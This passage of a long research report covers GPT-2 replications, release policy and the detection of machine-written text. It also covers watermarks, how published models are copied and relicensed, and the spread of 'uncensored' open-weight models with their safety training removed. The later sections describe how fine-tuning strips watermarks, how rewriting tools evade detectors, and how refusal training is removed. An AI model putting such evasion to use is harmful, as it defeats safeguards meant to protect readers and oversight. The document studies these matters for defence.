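They then rebuilt the dataset from the description in OpenAI's paper and called the result OpenWebText. They started from links in Reddit posts with more than three upvotes and left out Wikipedia, because common tests of language models use it. A program extracted the text from each page and kept only English. Another program compared documents by overlapping five-word sequences and removed those that were too similar. The students also dropped everything shorter than 128 tokens, since short documents tended to be less coherent.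 Here too they could start from existing open-source code for collecting the pages, and OpenAI had published the program that turns text into GPT-2's tokens.

OpenGPT-2 had perplexities similar to the original GPT-2's on most test datasets, which is good evidence that the students had come close to reproducing it. This doesn't prove that the two models wrote equally well, and the students' post includes a sample of the output but no test with readers.

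Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000, the market value of computing that Google donated through its TensorFlow Research Cloud. The students borrowed Zellers's reasoning as well as the code. They argued that publishing their model was a reasonable step towards defence, because many people could reproduce GPT-2 and large language models were the best means of detecting generated text.

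### What Grover's code contributed

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had tried to reproduce GPT-2 a few months earlier without Grover's code. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimates spending about 200 hours, most of them in April and May, and €600 to €800 on cloud services. Here too, Google donated the main training run, which used 512 processor cores for about a week. At the price the Grover team paid, the run would have cost about $25,800, the same as Grover-Mega, which used half as many cores for twice as long.

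Leahy spent much of the time on engineering problems. For example, Google's documentation described a way to link several processors that the software did not support, and Leahy discovered this only after hours of looking for a mistake in code that had worked on one processor. *GPT2*, the page that hosts the code, also warns that the finished model does not match the original GPT-2's performance and that Leahy had found no error that would explain the gap.

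Comparing the two projects suggests that working code and tested settings saved the Brown students a lot of trouble. The comparison can't show how much, because it covers only two projects, which also used different training data. A third project, *GPT2-ML*, also suggests that reusing code helped. Zhang (2019) used scripts based on Grover's and 256 of Google's donated cores to train a Chinese model with 1.5 billion weights.

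None of this required the weights of Grover-Mega. The Grover team vetted everyone who applied for those weights, but the code for training a comparable model was already public. Restricting one part of a release may therefore do little if people can easily rebuild it using another part. OpenAI had withheld its training code in February partly for this reason, and Grover's release supplied a close substitute four months later.

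Zellers defended releasing Grover on the grounds that it was easy to replicate, and releasing the code made that claim more accurate. The $35,000 price covers data and computing, but a newcomer without the code would also have needed the skill to make a large training run work.

Even so, Grover's code was not essential to the spread of such models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had published code for training a much larger model. Someone would probably have released a comparable model soon. Grover's code made OpenGPT-2 possible sooner and easy enough for two beginners to build, so the marginal risk of publishing the code, the harm it added beyond what people could already do, was probably small.

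AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, files the Brown project under "model theft". That label is misleading, because the students took nothing that OpenAI had kept private. The entry more usefully warns that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same before defenders were ready. A government could easily have paid the $50,000 cost, but most individuals could not have, and the students succeeded because Google paid for them. Leahy recalls that Google asked for no rigorous qualifications or formal application, so Google helped projects that it might have slowed.

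Most groups that could reproduce GPT-2 chose not to publish the result. Hugging Face kept its large version private, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a version with 345 million weights. Leahy planned to publish on 1 July unless someone offered a convincing reason not to, then decided against it after talking with other researchers. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, Leahy worried that even a weak model could give someone a head start on training a better one. OpenAI saw this restraint as a sign that coordination between developers was "difficult, but possible". The restraint ended later that month, when one capable group disagreed.

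### Whether defence research needs the weights

Zellers wanted other researchers to extend the Grover team's study of attacks and defences. With Grover's weights, a researcher could try other ways of choosing tokens, generate other kinds of articles, or fine-tune the model into a detector. Zellers considered offering only an interface that hid the weights, but expected it would either fail to keep out malicious users or hinder research.

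In May, OpenAI tried another compromise by publishing about 250,000 generated texts for each combination of model and sampling setting, including texts from the two models it was withholding. Anyone could use these texts to train a detector without having the generator.

In OpenAI's own tests, the best detector was based on RoBERTa, Facebook's version of BERT. Fine-tuned on GPT-2's output, it recognised text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy. It consistently did better than a GPT-2 detector of equal size, so defenders trying to detect ordinary GPT-2 text needed examples of the output more than the weights. Solaiman and colleagues note that RoBERTa's advantage partly contradicts the Grover paper, which had found that the generator makes the best detector.

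A fixed collection of examples is less helpful against an adversary who changes the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, one simple detector's accuracy fell from 83–85% to 76%. The Middlebury researchers also found that fine-tuning GPT-2 made its text much harder for Grover to detect. Such tests require the model's weights, so Zellers was right that some defence research depends on them.

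Developers can give researchers access to models without releasing them to everyone. OpenAI shared its larger models with four institutions, Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, after long negotiations. Its standard agreement required a progress update every four weeks and a copy of any paper 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block a paper on safety grounds. The Grover team gave more than 30 groups access through a simpler application. Both schemes kept the largest model from the general public, but neither developer thought its own scheme could easily grow.

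Zellers also disliked having written the rules alone, since another laboratory might choose quite different ones for a stronger model. The *Gradient* essay suggested letting a paper's reviewers study a smaller model's code and then vote on publishing the weights. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Outside testers could then report unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut off their access.

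OpenWebText, a public imitation of the data that OpenAI had withheld, gives the argument for openness some unexpected support. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), the dataset was instrumental in the development of RoBERTa. OpenAI built its best detector of GPT-2 text on RoBERTa, so the detector benefited from OpenWebText too.

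The dataset also outlasted the model the students had made it for. From February into April 2023 it was the most downloaded of the 20,000 datasets on the Hub, peaking at about 1.2 million downloads in February. Automated programs probably made some of these downloads. Gokaslan said the demand arose because OpenAI had never released the original dataset, so researchers used the copy as their standard.

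### What the delay achieved

OpenAI said in February that withholding the full GPT-2 could not prevent others from having such a model, and that its aim was to gain time. The policy delayed the appearance of a public model of that size by about six months, until the Brown students released OpenGPT-2. OpenAI published its own three months later. OpenAI's critics often treated OpenGPT-2 as proof that withholding had failed, but it confirmed a limit that OpenAI had already acknowledged.

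During those nine months, OpenAI and its partners measured how credible readers found the text, showed that extremists could fine-tune the model, published samples for other researchers and built a better detector. Releasing everything in February would not have stopped this work, but the results would have come after the largest model was already public. OpenAI also hoped the public would become more sceptical of what it reads, but nobody measured whether it did.

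The lack of visible misuse can't show that the delay prevented any. People could already download the smaller models, and OpenAI found no campaigns that used those either. If hardly anyone wanted to misuse GPT-2 in 2019, releasing the largest version at once might have done no more harm, and any state agencies that did want it could have trained their own. The delay could have made a difference mainly for groups that could run a downloaded model but couldn't pay to train one, and OpenAI saw little sign that such groups were trying to misuse GPT-2.

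Jack Clark, who helped to write OpenAI's announcement, returned to the decision five years later. He compared forecasting AI risks to trading on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024). A developer that delays a release too early uses up other people's patience on a model that few want to misuse.

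A delay also depends on keeping the weights secure. Solaiman later estimated that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by letting people use it on hosted machines before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

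## Whether releasing a generator still helps to detect its text

Zellers and colleagues argued that if developers kept their generators private, "there will be little recourse against adversarial attacks". Later research supports only part of this. Open models help people who build detectors, but a defender rarely needs the weights of the particular generator, and a good supply of its text is usually more useful. Open weights also let users change a model or run it without a watermark, which makes its text harder to recognise.

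How much a release helps depends on the method of detection.

| Method | What the defender needs | How open weights help | How open weights hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on labelled texts | Many examples of human and machine text | Anyone can generate examples, including from fine-tuned versions | Users can alter the model until its text no longer resembles the examples |
| A test of how probable the text is | The weights of some language model | They supply the probabilities | The test may fail on text from an altered model |
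| A watermark added during generation | The cooperation of whoever runs the generator, and a secret key | Researchers can study and improve watermarks | The user runs the software and need not add the mark |

### Classifiers trained on examples

Grover's detector is a trained classifier, as is the one OpenAI released in 2019, which recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. At that time, defenders could get examples from a withheld model only if its developer published some. Companies now sell access to their closed models, so anyone can buy as many examples as they can afford.

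Early commercial detectors had a poor reputation. A 2023 test of 14 tools found them "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. Newer ones are much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés. For every passage, they had each of four closed models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a counterpart of similar length and content. They then ran all the texts through three commercial detectors and a free one. The free one, like OpenAI's detector, was a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GPT-2's output. The results for news were as follows.

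| Detector | Human-written news wrongly flagged | Machine-written news missed, depending on the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 0 to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 0 to 1.0% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0 to 1.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text | 78% | 6 to 14% |

These figures overstate the accuracy of all four detectors. A detector gives each text a score, and texts scoring above a chosen cut-off count as machine-written. Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off that worked best on the test passages themselves, which a real user can't do. With the cut-off fixed halfway up the scale and all kinds of text pooled, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1 to 3% of the machine-written ones. Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages written by Claude Opus 4.

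The results count against the strong form of Grover's claim. None of the four generators has public weights, yet two of the commercial detectors caught nearly all their text at either cut-off. The free detector failed, although its weights and those of GPT-2, the generator it was trained to detect, are public. It scored a machine-written news article higher than a human-written one only 40 to 47% of the time, which is worse than chance. It had presumably learned patterns in GPT-2's text that newer models don't share. Recent examples of generated text are therefore more important for training a detector than access to any one set of weights.

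Published detectors need other maintenance. Ji and colleagues, the students who tested Grover in 2021, said setting it up was one of the hardest parts of their project. They had to repair the published detection script because it did not use the article's content.

### Unfamiliar generators, imitation and editing

It is hard to know how well commercial detectors work on text from generators they weren't trained on, because the companies keep their training data private. In an encouraging early result, Zellers and colleagues found that a Grover detector trained only on Grover's articles recognised news from the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, but GPT-2 had the same design and size as Grover-Mega. More recently, Xu, Zhong and colleagues found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) that commercial detectors classify text from raw pretrained open models as mostly human, unlike text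 from the chat-tuned versions. Since the weights of those raw models are public, detector makers can use them to generate training examples and try to improve detection.

Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, all from before 2022, by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three recent closed models wrote some passages from a plain request of a few words. For others, they saw five passages by a particular author and wrote something new in that author's style.

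| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Machine, plain request, missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Machine, imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Imitated scientific writing was the hardest to detect. Each detector missed 24 to 29% of it, compared with 1 to 5% of imitated fiction. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss because a machine had written the whole passage. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6%. Either way, the near-perfect scores apply to text from people who make no effort to vary the style.

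Detectors make the opposite error on lightly edited text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), researchers had language models polish the abstracts of scientific papers. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and GPTZero flagged 38%, although people had certainly written the originals. The figures were 80% and 49% for abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but some of those authors may already have used a language model. Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on the rule being enforced. The model did choose some of the words, but having it correct the grammar of a finished abstract is quite different from having it write the abstract.

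Results also differ for commercial tools that rewrite machine text to make it look human. Jabarian and Imas tried one and found that GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten passages, while Pangram caught nearly all the longer ones. In the 2026 study of abstracts, detectors caught fewer than 4% of the rewritten texts. These results show that a detector's measured accuracy can be out of date within a year, but not whether rewriting tools have overtaken detectors in general, because the two studies used different texts and were a year apart. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular public audits.

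Short texts remain difficult to detect, as they were for Grover. Originality.ai gave no score for some passages of fewer than 50 words. On these short passages, GPTZero's ability to rank machine text above human text fell from at least 96% on the full set to as low as 78% for some combinations of genre and generator. Pangram stayed at 96% or higher, but it missed noticeably more of the short news passages written by two of the models. A false-news campaign on social media may consist mostly of texts this short.

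### Tests that use a model's own probabilities

Another method needs no labelled examples. To a language model, machine-written text tends to sit on a small peak of probability, so that almost any change of wording makes it less probable. People choose words for other reasons, and a change to their text is more likely to raise its probability. The test makes k slightly altered copies of a text x, usually by having another model refill some gaps, and compares them with the original:

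$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Here p is the probability that the detecting model gives a text, and x̃ᵢ is an altered copy. If a text has a log-probability of −300 and its copies average −330, d is 30, which suggests that a machine wrote it. If another text has a log-probability of −340 and its copies average −345, d is only 5, which suggests that a person wrote it.

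If Grover's developers were right, the generator's own probabilities should work best for detecting its text. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, using 23 detecting models and 15 generators. For each generator, they mixed 300 human texts with 300 machine-written ones and measured how often a random machine text got a higher d than a random human text. Guessing would score 0.5.

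OPT-6.7B, an open-weight model from Facebook with 6.7 billion weights, scored 0.91 at detecting its own text. GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million weights from a different developer, scored 0.86 on the same text. The smallest OPT model had the best average across all generators, only 0.07 below the generators' average on their own text. It scored 0.81 on text from ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI has never published, while OPT-6.7B scored 0.58.

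The small models' advantage is surprising because larger detectors usually did better in the Grover experiments. But Grover's detector was trained on labelled examples, and these models were not. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that a large model also gives human writing a high probability, which narrows the gap the test depends on. A large model is also less likely to favour text from models smaller than itself, while small models favour text from a wider range of generators.

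This method benefits from open models because the defender needs one to compute probabilities, but almost any will do. Keeping one generator private therefore hinders the defender little as long as others are public. The method is also much weaker than a good classifier. A score of 0.81 means that it misorders about one pair in five. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, the commercial detectors misordered at most one pair in 25 for any genre and generator, though on different texts.

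### Watermarks and who runs the software

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the generating software deliberately puts into a text. When a company runs a model for its customers, it also runs the program that picks each token. In a common scheme, this program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select part of the vocabulary, perhaps a quarter, and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If a text of n tokens contains g favoured ones, and the favoured share of the vocabulary is γ, the test computes

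$$z = \frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

A human text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. If a text contains 90, z is 6.5, and the probability of getting that many by chance is far below one in a million, provided the tokens are independent. Unlike a classifier, a watermark lets a defender calculate the risk of a false accusation in advance. It also works no matter how human the text sounds.

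But the company's program adds the watermark after the model's weights have supplied ordinary probabilities. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs the generation program on their own machine, and the developer can't make them include the watermarking step or see whether they did. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, conclude that watermarks of this kind don't apply to open models. A verifier can therefore infer very little from the absence of a mark, although finding one is good evidence that a machine wrote the text.

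Researchers have therefore tried to train the pattern into the weights, so that ordinary software produces marked text. *MarkTune* (2025) is one such method, and *OpenStamp* (2026) changes the layer that scores each possible next token. The mark then has to survive the changes users make to the model, and many people download an open model to fine-tune it. Gloaguen and colleagues put several kinds of mark into a version of Llama 2 and measured how many texts they could still recognise after common changes that weren't meant to remove the mark, while allowing 5% of unmarked texts to be flagged by mistake. For the scheme described above, they recognised 99% of marked texts at first and 98 to 99% after quantization to 4 bits. After a short round of full fine-tuning on general web text they recognised 35%, and after a longer one 22%.

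Later marking methods survive fine-tuning better, but it still weakens them. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), Xue, Zhao and colleagues report recognising 92% of marked texts with 1% false alarms. After a longer round of fine-tuning, they could still recognise 37%, at 5% false alarms, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. Their scheme also requires the model's owner to keep the detector private, so a platform checking an article would need help from every developer whose model might have generated it. Models published earlier would still carry no mark.

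European rules now depend partly on such marks. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents a voluntary code to help companies meet transparency duties that apply from 2 August 2026. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the code's first draft suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training. On current evidence, this would help to identify text from unmodified models much more than text from fine-tuned ones.

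### How many flagged articles a machine really wrote

As the earlier count of 10,000 articles showed, most of a detector's flags can be wrong when machine-written articles are rare. Let π be the share of articles that a machine wrote, s the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of human-written articles that it flags by mistake. Among flagged articles, the share that a machine really wrote is

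$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

For a detector that is right 92% of the time on both kinds, with 1% of articles machine-written, this gives

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.92}{0.01 \times 0.92 + 0.99 \times 0.08} = \frac{0.0092}{0.0884} \approx 0.104$$

So only about 10% of the flags would be correct. The table applies the same formula to two of the detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested on news, using each detector's average over the four generators.

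| Detector | Share of flags that are correct if machines wrote 1% of articles | If machines wrote 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Right 92% of the time on both kinds | 10% | 56% |
| GPTZero | 50% | 92% |
| Pangram | 93% | 99% |

GPTZero and Pangram both catch more than 99% of the machine-written news here, so nearly all the difference between them comes from false alarms. The false-alarm rates were measured on only 300 human-written news articles. A detector that made no mistakes on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%, and at that rate Pangram would be no more reliable than GPTZero is in the table.

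Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) did a larger check in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers had published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was using ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.1%. They then ran it on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had put online between June and September 2025, and it flagged 17,059, or 9.1%. At the same false-alarm rate, about 170 of those flags, or 1%, would be mistakes.

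That estimate is probably too favourable. The older opinion pieces came from major newspapers, while most of the newer articles came from smaller ones. When Russell and colleagues ran 1,000 of the articles through GPTZero, its verdicts matched 98% of Pangram's "human" verdicts but only 78% of its "AI" verdicts. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. Still, the flagged share is about 90 times the measured error rate, so false alarms alone are very unlikely to explain it. The study is better evidence about newspapers as a whole than about any one reporter, and Russell and colleagues warn against using it to accuse individuals.

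### Machine-written news and false news

Grover's detector predicts whether a human or a machine wrote an article, not whether the article is true. Even in 2019, machine-written articles could be true, such as those from sites in RealNews that filled templates with financial data. Language models have since made machine writing common in legitimate newsrooms.

Among the newspaper articles that Pangram flagged in 2025, 43% appeared to mix human and machine writing. Machine text was most common in weather reports (28%) and much rarer in reports on war or crime (4 to 5%). Newspapers with a circulation of more than 100,000 used it in 1.7% of articles, compared with 9.3% for smaller ones, some of which have very few reporters. In one case, the detector classified an article as human-written except for a quotation about a school grant, which was probably already machine-written when the reporter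 received it.

Readers usually can't tell when a newspaper article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use.

A detector of machine authorship can't separate these uses from propaganda. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed this with Grover's own detector. The researchers had Grover add short answers to questions about CNN articles. For a report on Argentina's grain tax, it named the wrong politician as having called for dialogue, but correctly gave the farmers' complaint about higher taxes. The researchers sorted the answers into true and false and fine-tuned Grover-Mega to tell them apart. Grover-Mega could spot a single machine-written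 sentence in a human article with high accuracy, but it was only 71% accurate at judging whether the sentence was true.

In a second test, Schuster and colleagues made *New York Times* articles false by adding or deleting a few negations. The detector was right 53% of the time with two changes, barely better than guessing, and 65% of the time with ten. They explain that people tend to write differently when they lie, while a language model writes in the same style whether its claims are true or false. Journalists had also written nearly all the words in the altered articles. Catching such changes requires checking the claims against other sources.

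Machine authorship is still a warning sign. Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that Pangram classified as fully machine-written and 100 that it classified as human-written. They found invented quotations, wrong figures or similar errors in 41 of the first group and five of the second. But out of every 10,000 articles in the newspaper sample, only about 524 were fully machine-written, while 9,085 were human-written. At these error rates, 215 of the machine-written articles and 454 of the human-written ones would contain such an error. Leaving aside the mixed articles, a platform that removed everything machine-written would lose 309 articles with no such error and keep about two-thirds of the faulty ones. That two-thirds estimate relies on only five faulty human-written articles, so the real share could be nearer half or above 80%.

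European law also treats some machine-written news differently from the rest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* describes a duty to label machine-generated text on matters of public interest when no person has reviewed it or taken editorial control. A newspaper whose editor checks a machine-written report before publishing it falls outside that duty, even if a detector would identify the whole report as machine-written.

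## How published models are copied, changed and passed on

Watermarks and detectors work less well on altered models, and people often alter published models. After a developer uploads a checkpoint, other people fine-tune it, train adapters for it, merge it with other models or store its weights with fewer bits. Many then upload the result, a derivative model, under their own names. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the links between original and derivative models among 1.86 million models on the Hub.

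### Family trees

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a new set and needs no training at all. People usually merge several fine-tuned versions of one base model, because their tables of weights have the same shape. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, give the formula for one common method. If B is a table of weights in the base model and Wᵢ is the same table in the i-th fine-tuned version, the merged table is

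$$W = B + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - B)$$

Fine-tuning changed the weight by Wᵢ − B, and λᵢ sets how much of that change to keep. Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the base model, 0.34 in a version fine-tuned for programming and 0.28 in one fine-tuned for storytelling. If both λ values are 0.5, the merged weight is 0.30 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.31.

Laufer and colleagues draw each base model and its derivatives as a family tree. One of their examples is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, whose tree contains 147 models in five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantized conversions. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, so the remaining 128 models all descend from those two.

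So most models in the Granite family come from IBM only indirectly. A person who downloads a fifth-generation model depends on the work of several uploaders, who may not know one another. As with the faulty Mistral configuration, a correction from IBM wouldn't reach the 146 derivatives automatically.

Other families are larger and deeper, and some lines run to nearly 40 generations. Quantized conversions and adapters seldom have descendants, so the long lines consist mainly of fine-tunes. The ten largest families each grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. A merged model has two or more parents and can join separate families.

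### Checking a model's parentage

Laufer and colleagues could include only the relationships that uploaders had declared. The Hub has a field for naming a model's parent, but uploaders can leave it blank, and nobody checks what they enter. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier study by Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues, which found that more than 60% of models on the Hub named no parent. Some of those are original models, but many must be derivatives, so the real families are larger than the published trees.

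Developers' accounts of where a model came from are sometimes publicly disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how much the weights varied within each layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of measurements. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it. A year earlier, outsiders had shown that the Llama3-V project was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

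Bin Adil and Aamir built a program that makes such checks routine. It reads the same positions in two models' tables of weights and compares the resulting lists of numbers, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative scores close to 1 against its parent. Two separately trained models score close to 0, even if they have the same design. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The program needed to read only 149 megabytes of the copy's 4.4 gigabytes.

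The program can also estimate the proportions in which models were merged. Fine-tuned versions of one base model have raw weights so similar that they are hard to tell apart, so the program subtracts the base model from each version and searches for the proportions that best reproduce the merged model. For one merge with published proportions, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested whether the program could identify a model's parent. They took 15 models whose developers had documented their origins and compared each with eight possible parents. The program identified the right parent in all 13 cases where one was present and made no false matches among the other 107 pairs. This is a good result, but the test was small and nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that a determined person can disguise copied weights. Their method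 also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers without copying any weights.

### Licences and model cards

Whoever uploads a derivative model chooses its licence label and writes its model card, and both often differ from the parent model's. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000 pairs. They ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran in the same direction. The resulting ranking fits 84% of the changes, whereas the best ranking would fit little more than half if the changes were random.

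Licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive. Google's licence for its Gemma models comes first in the ranking, followed by two of Meta's Llama licences. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids certain uses, such as sexual chatbots. When derivatives drop the Gemma licence, the most common replacements are the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which have no such bans.

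A changed label doesn't prove that the uploader broke the parent model's terms, since the original agreement may be among the derivative's other files. But an uploader can't normally cancel those terms by choosing a different label, so anyone who downloads the derivative may still have to follow terms that its page doesn't mention. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action.

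More licence conditions disappear when programmers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed licences from the Hub into 136,375 software projects whose code loads a published model. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, the application had a more permissive licence that dropped restrictions in the model's licence. Licences written for machine learning often limit how people may use a model, and applications kept these licences in only 0.4% of cases.

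The 35.5% figure probably includes some harmless cases. A project's licence covers its own code, and a project that downloads the model at run time doesn't redistribute the weights. But Jewitt and colleagues found that machine-learning licences commonly require an application to include the original terms, whatever licence its own code has.

The permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause allow almost any use, provided that copies include the licence text and the relevant notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications in the study. Among applications that used a model with complete documents, only 5.75% kept the model's notice.

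A developer who selects "MIT" from a menu presumably means to allow reuse, so a lawsuit over a missing licence file seems unlikely. The missing file matters more to a company whose lawyers want written proof of permission. It also shows how little licence information reaches users. If a developer's licence forbids using a model for disinformation, someone who uses that model through an application may never learn of the ban.

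Documentation also gets shorter. When a parent model and its derivative both have model cards, the derivative's is on average about half as long, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derivatives have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". These phrases appear on fine-tunes and adapters, probably because common training programs write a card for the user. A short card can be adequate if it links to a good one for the parent. But an automatically generated card is unlikely to explain what new biases or errors the fine-tuning introduced, and the parent's card can't cover them.

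Base models often list many languages, while their derivatives tend to list one or a few, most often English. Laufer and colleagues see this as a sign of strong demand for English-language products. The labels don't show whether the derivatives have become worse at the languages they no longer list.

### Who makes the models that others build on

Two studies have measured which developers supply the models that people download. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records of the whole Hub, while Lambert and Brand concentrated on prominent language models. Both found that Chinese developers overtook American ones in 2025, but their figures for the two countries differ widely.

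| | Longpre and colleagues | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2020 to August 2025 | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Models | 851,000 of all kinds, including image and speech models | About 1,500 language models |
| What counts as a download | At most one per user per day | Any request for a model's files |
| Main correction | Leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads | Removes unusual spikes from the data before July 2025 |
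| China's share | 17.1% in the latest year | 56% of the total by March 2026 |
| United States' share | 15.8% in the latest year | 36% of the total by March 2026 |

The percentages in the last column come from Lambert and Brand's totals of 1.15 billion downloads for Chinese models, 723 million for American ones and 163 million for European ones. Every model on their list comes from one of these regions, so the shares add up to 100%. In Longpre and colleagues' data, by contrast, users with no declared organisation account for 33.8% of downloads and international online groups for 23.8%.

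Longpre and colleagues also correct for old models that software keeps downloading automatically. A vLLM test program, for example, repeatedly fetches a small Facebook model that hardly anyone uses. For their national shares, Longpre and colleagues therefore count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This removes much automatic traffic, but it also removes downloads by people still using older models. Their records cover only models that were still public when they collected the data, so deleted models are missing.

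Longpre and colleagues can credit downloads of a derivative model either to its uploader or to the developer of the base model. Their ranking for the latest year evidently credits the uploader, because lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, comes first with 16.4% of downloads. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it accounts for more than 22%. When one of these groups converts a Chinese model, downloads of the converted model count toward the international groups' share. China's 17.1% therefore understates how much people use models that originated there, and the American figure understates the use of American models in the same way.

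To measure concentration, Longpre and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. If developer i has a share sᵢ of all downloads, the index is

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The index of download concentration is 0.10 when ten developers have 10% of downloads each, and 0.52 when one has 70% and three others have 10% each. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads. The index then fell as hobbyists and online groups published their own models, many based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. It began rising again in 2025, when two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, together had about 14% of downloads.

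For language models, Lambert and Brand found much stronger concentration. Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about 82% of the Chinese total and almost twice as many as Meta's Llama models. Qwen's lead is even clearer among new derivatives, where its share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Over the same period, the European share fell from 58% to 4%. Lambert and Brand leave out conversions for running models on home computers, which would inflate the count, and derivatives with five or fewer downloads, but they still depend on uploaders to name the parent model.

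Most new derivatives in this count therefore start from Alibaba's decisions about training data, languages and safety training. The count doesn't measure how much people use Qwen models. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, publishes the number of tokens each one processes. DeepSeek accounted for 31.1% of the tokens processed by the ten most-used open models there in January 2026, and Xiaomi, another Chinese company, accounted for 27.2%. Xiaomi's model was only a month old and had few downloads from the Hub, but a service can supply thousands of customers from one download.

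### Uncensored models

People can modify published weights to remove the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They call the result an uncensored model. Once someone uploads it, other users convert and copy it like any other derivative.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, is the most recent large count of uncensored models on the Hub. It covers models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and lists 3,471 originals, whose makers removed the safety training themselves, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, and 547 merges. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards, which 10a Labs attributes to automation.

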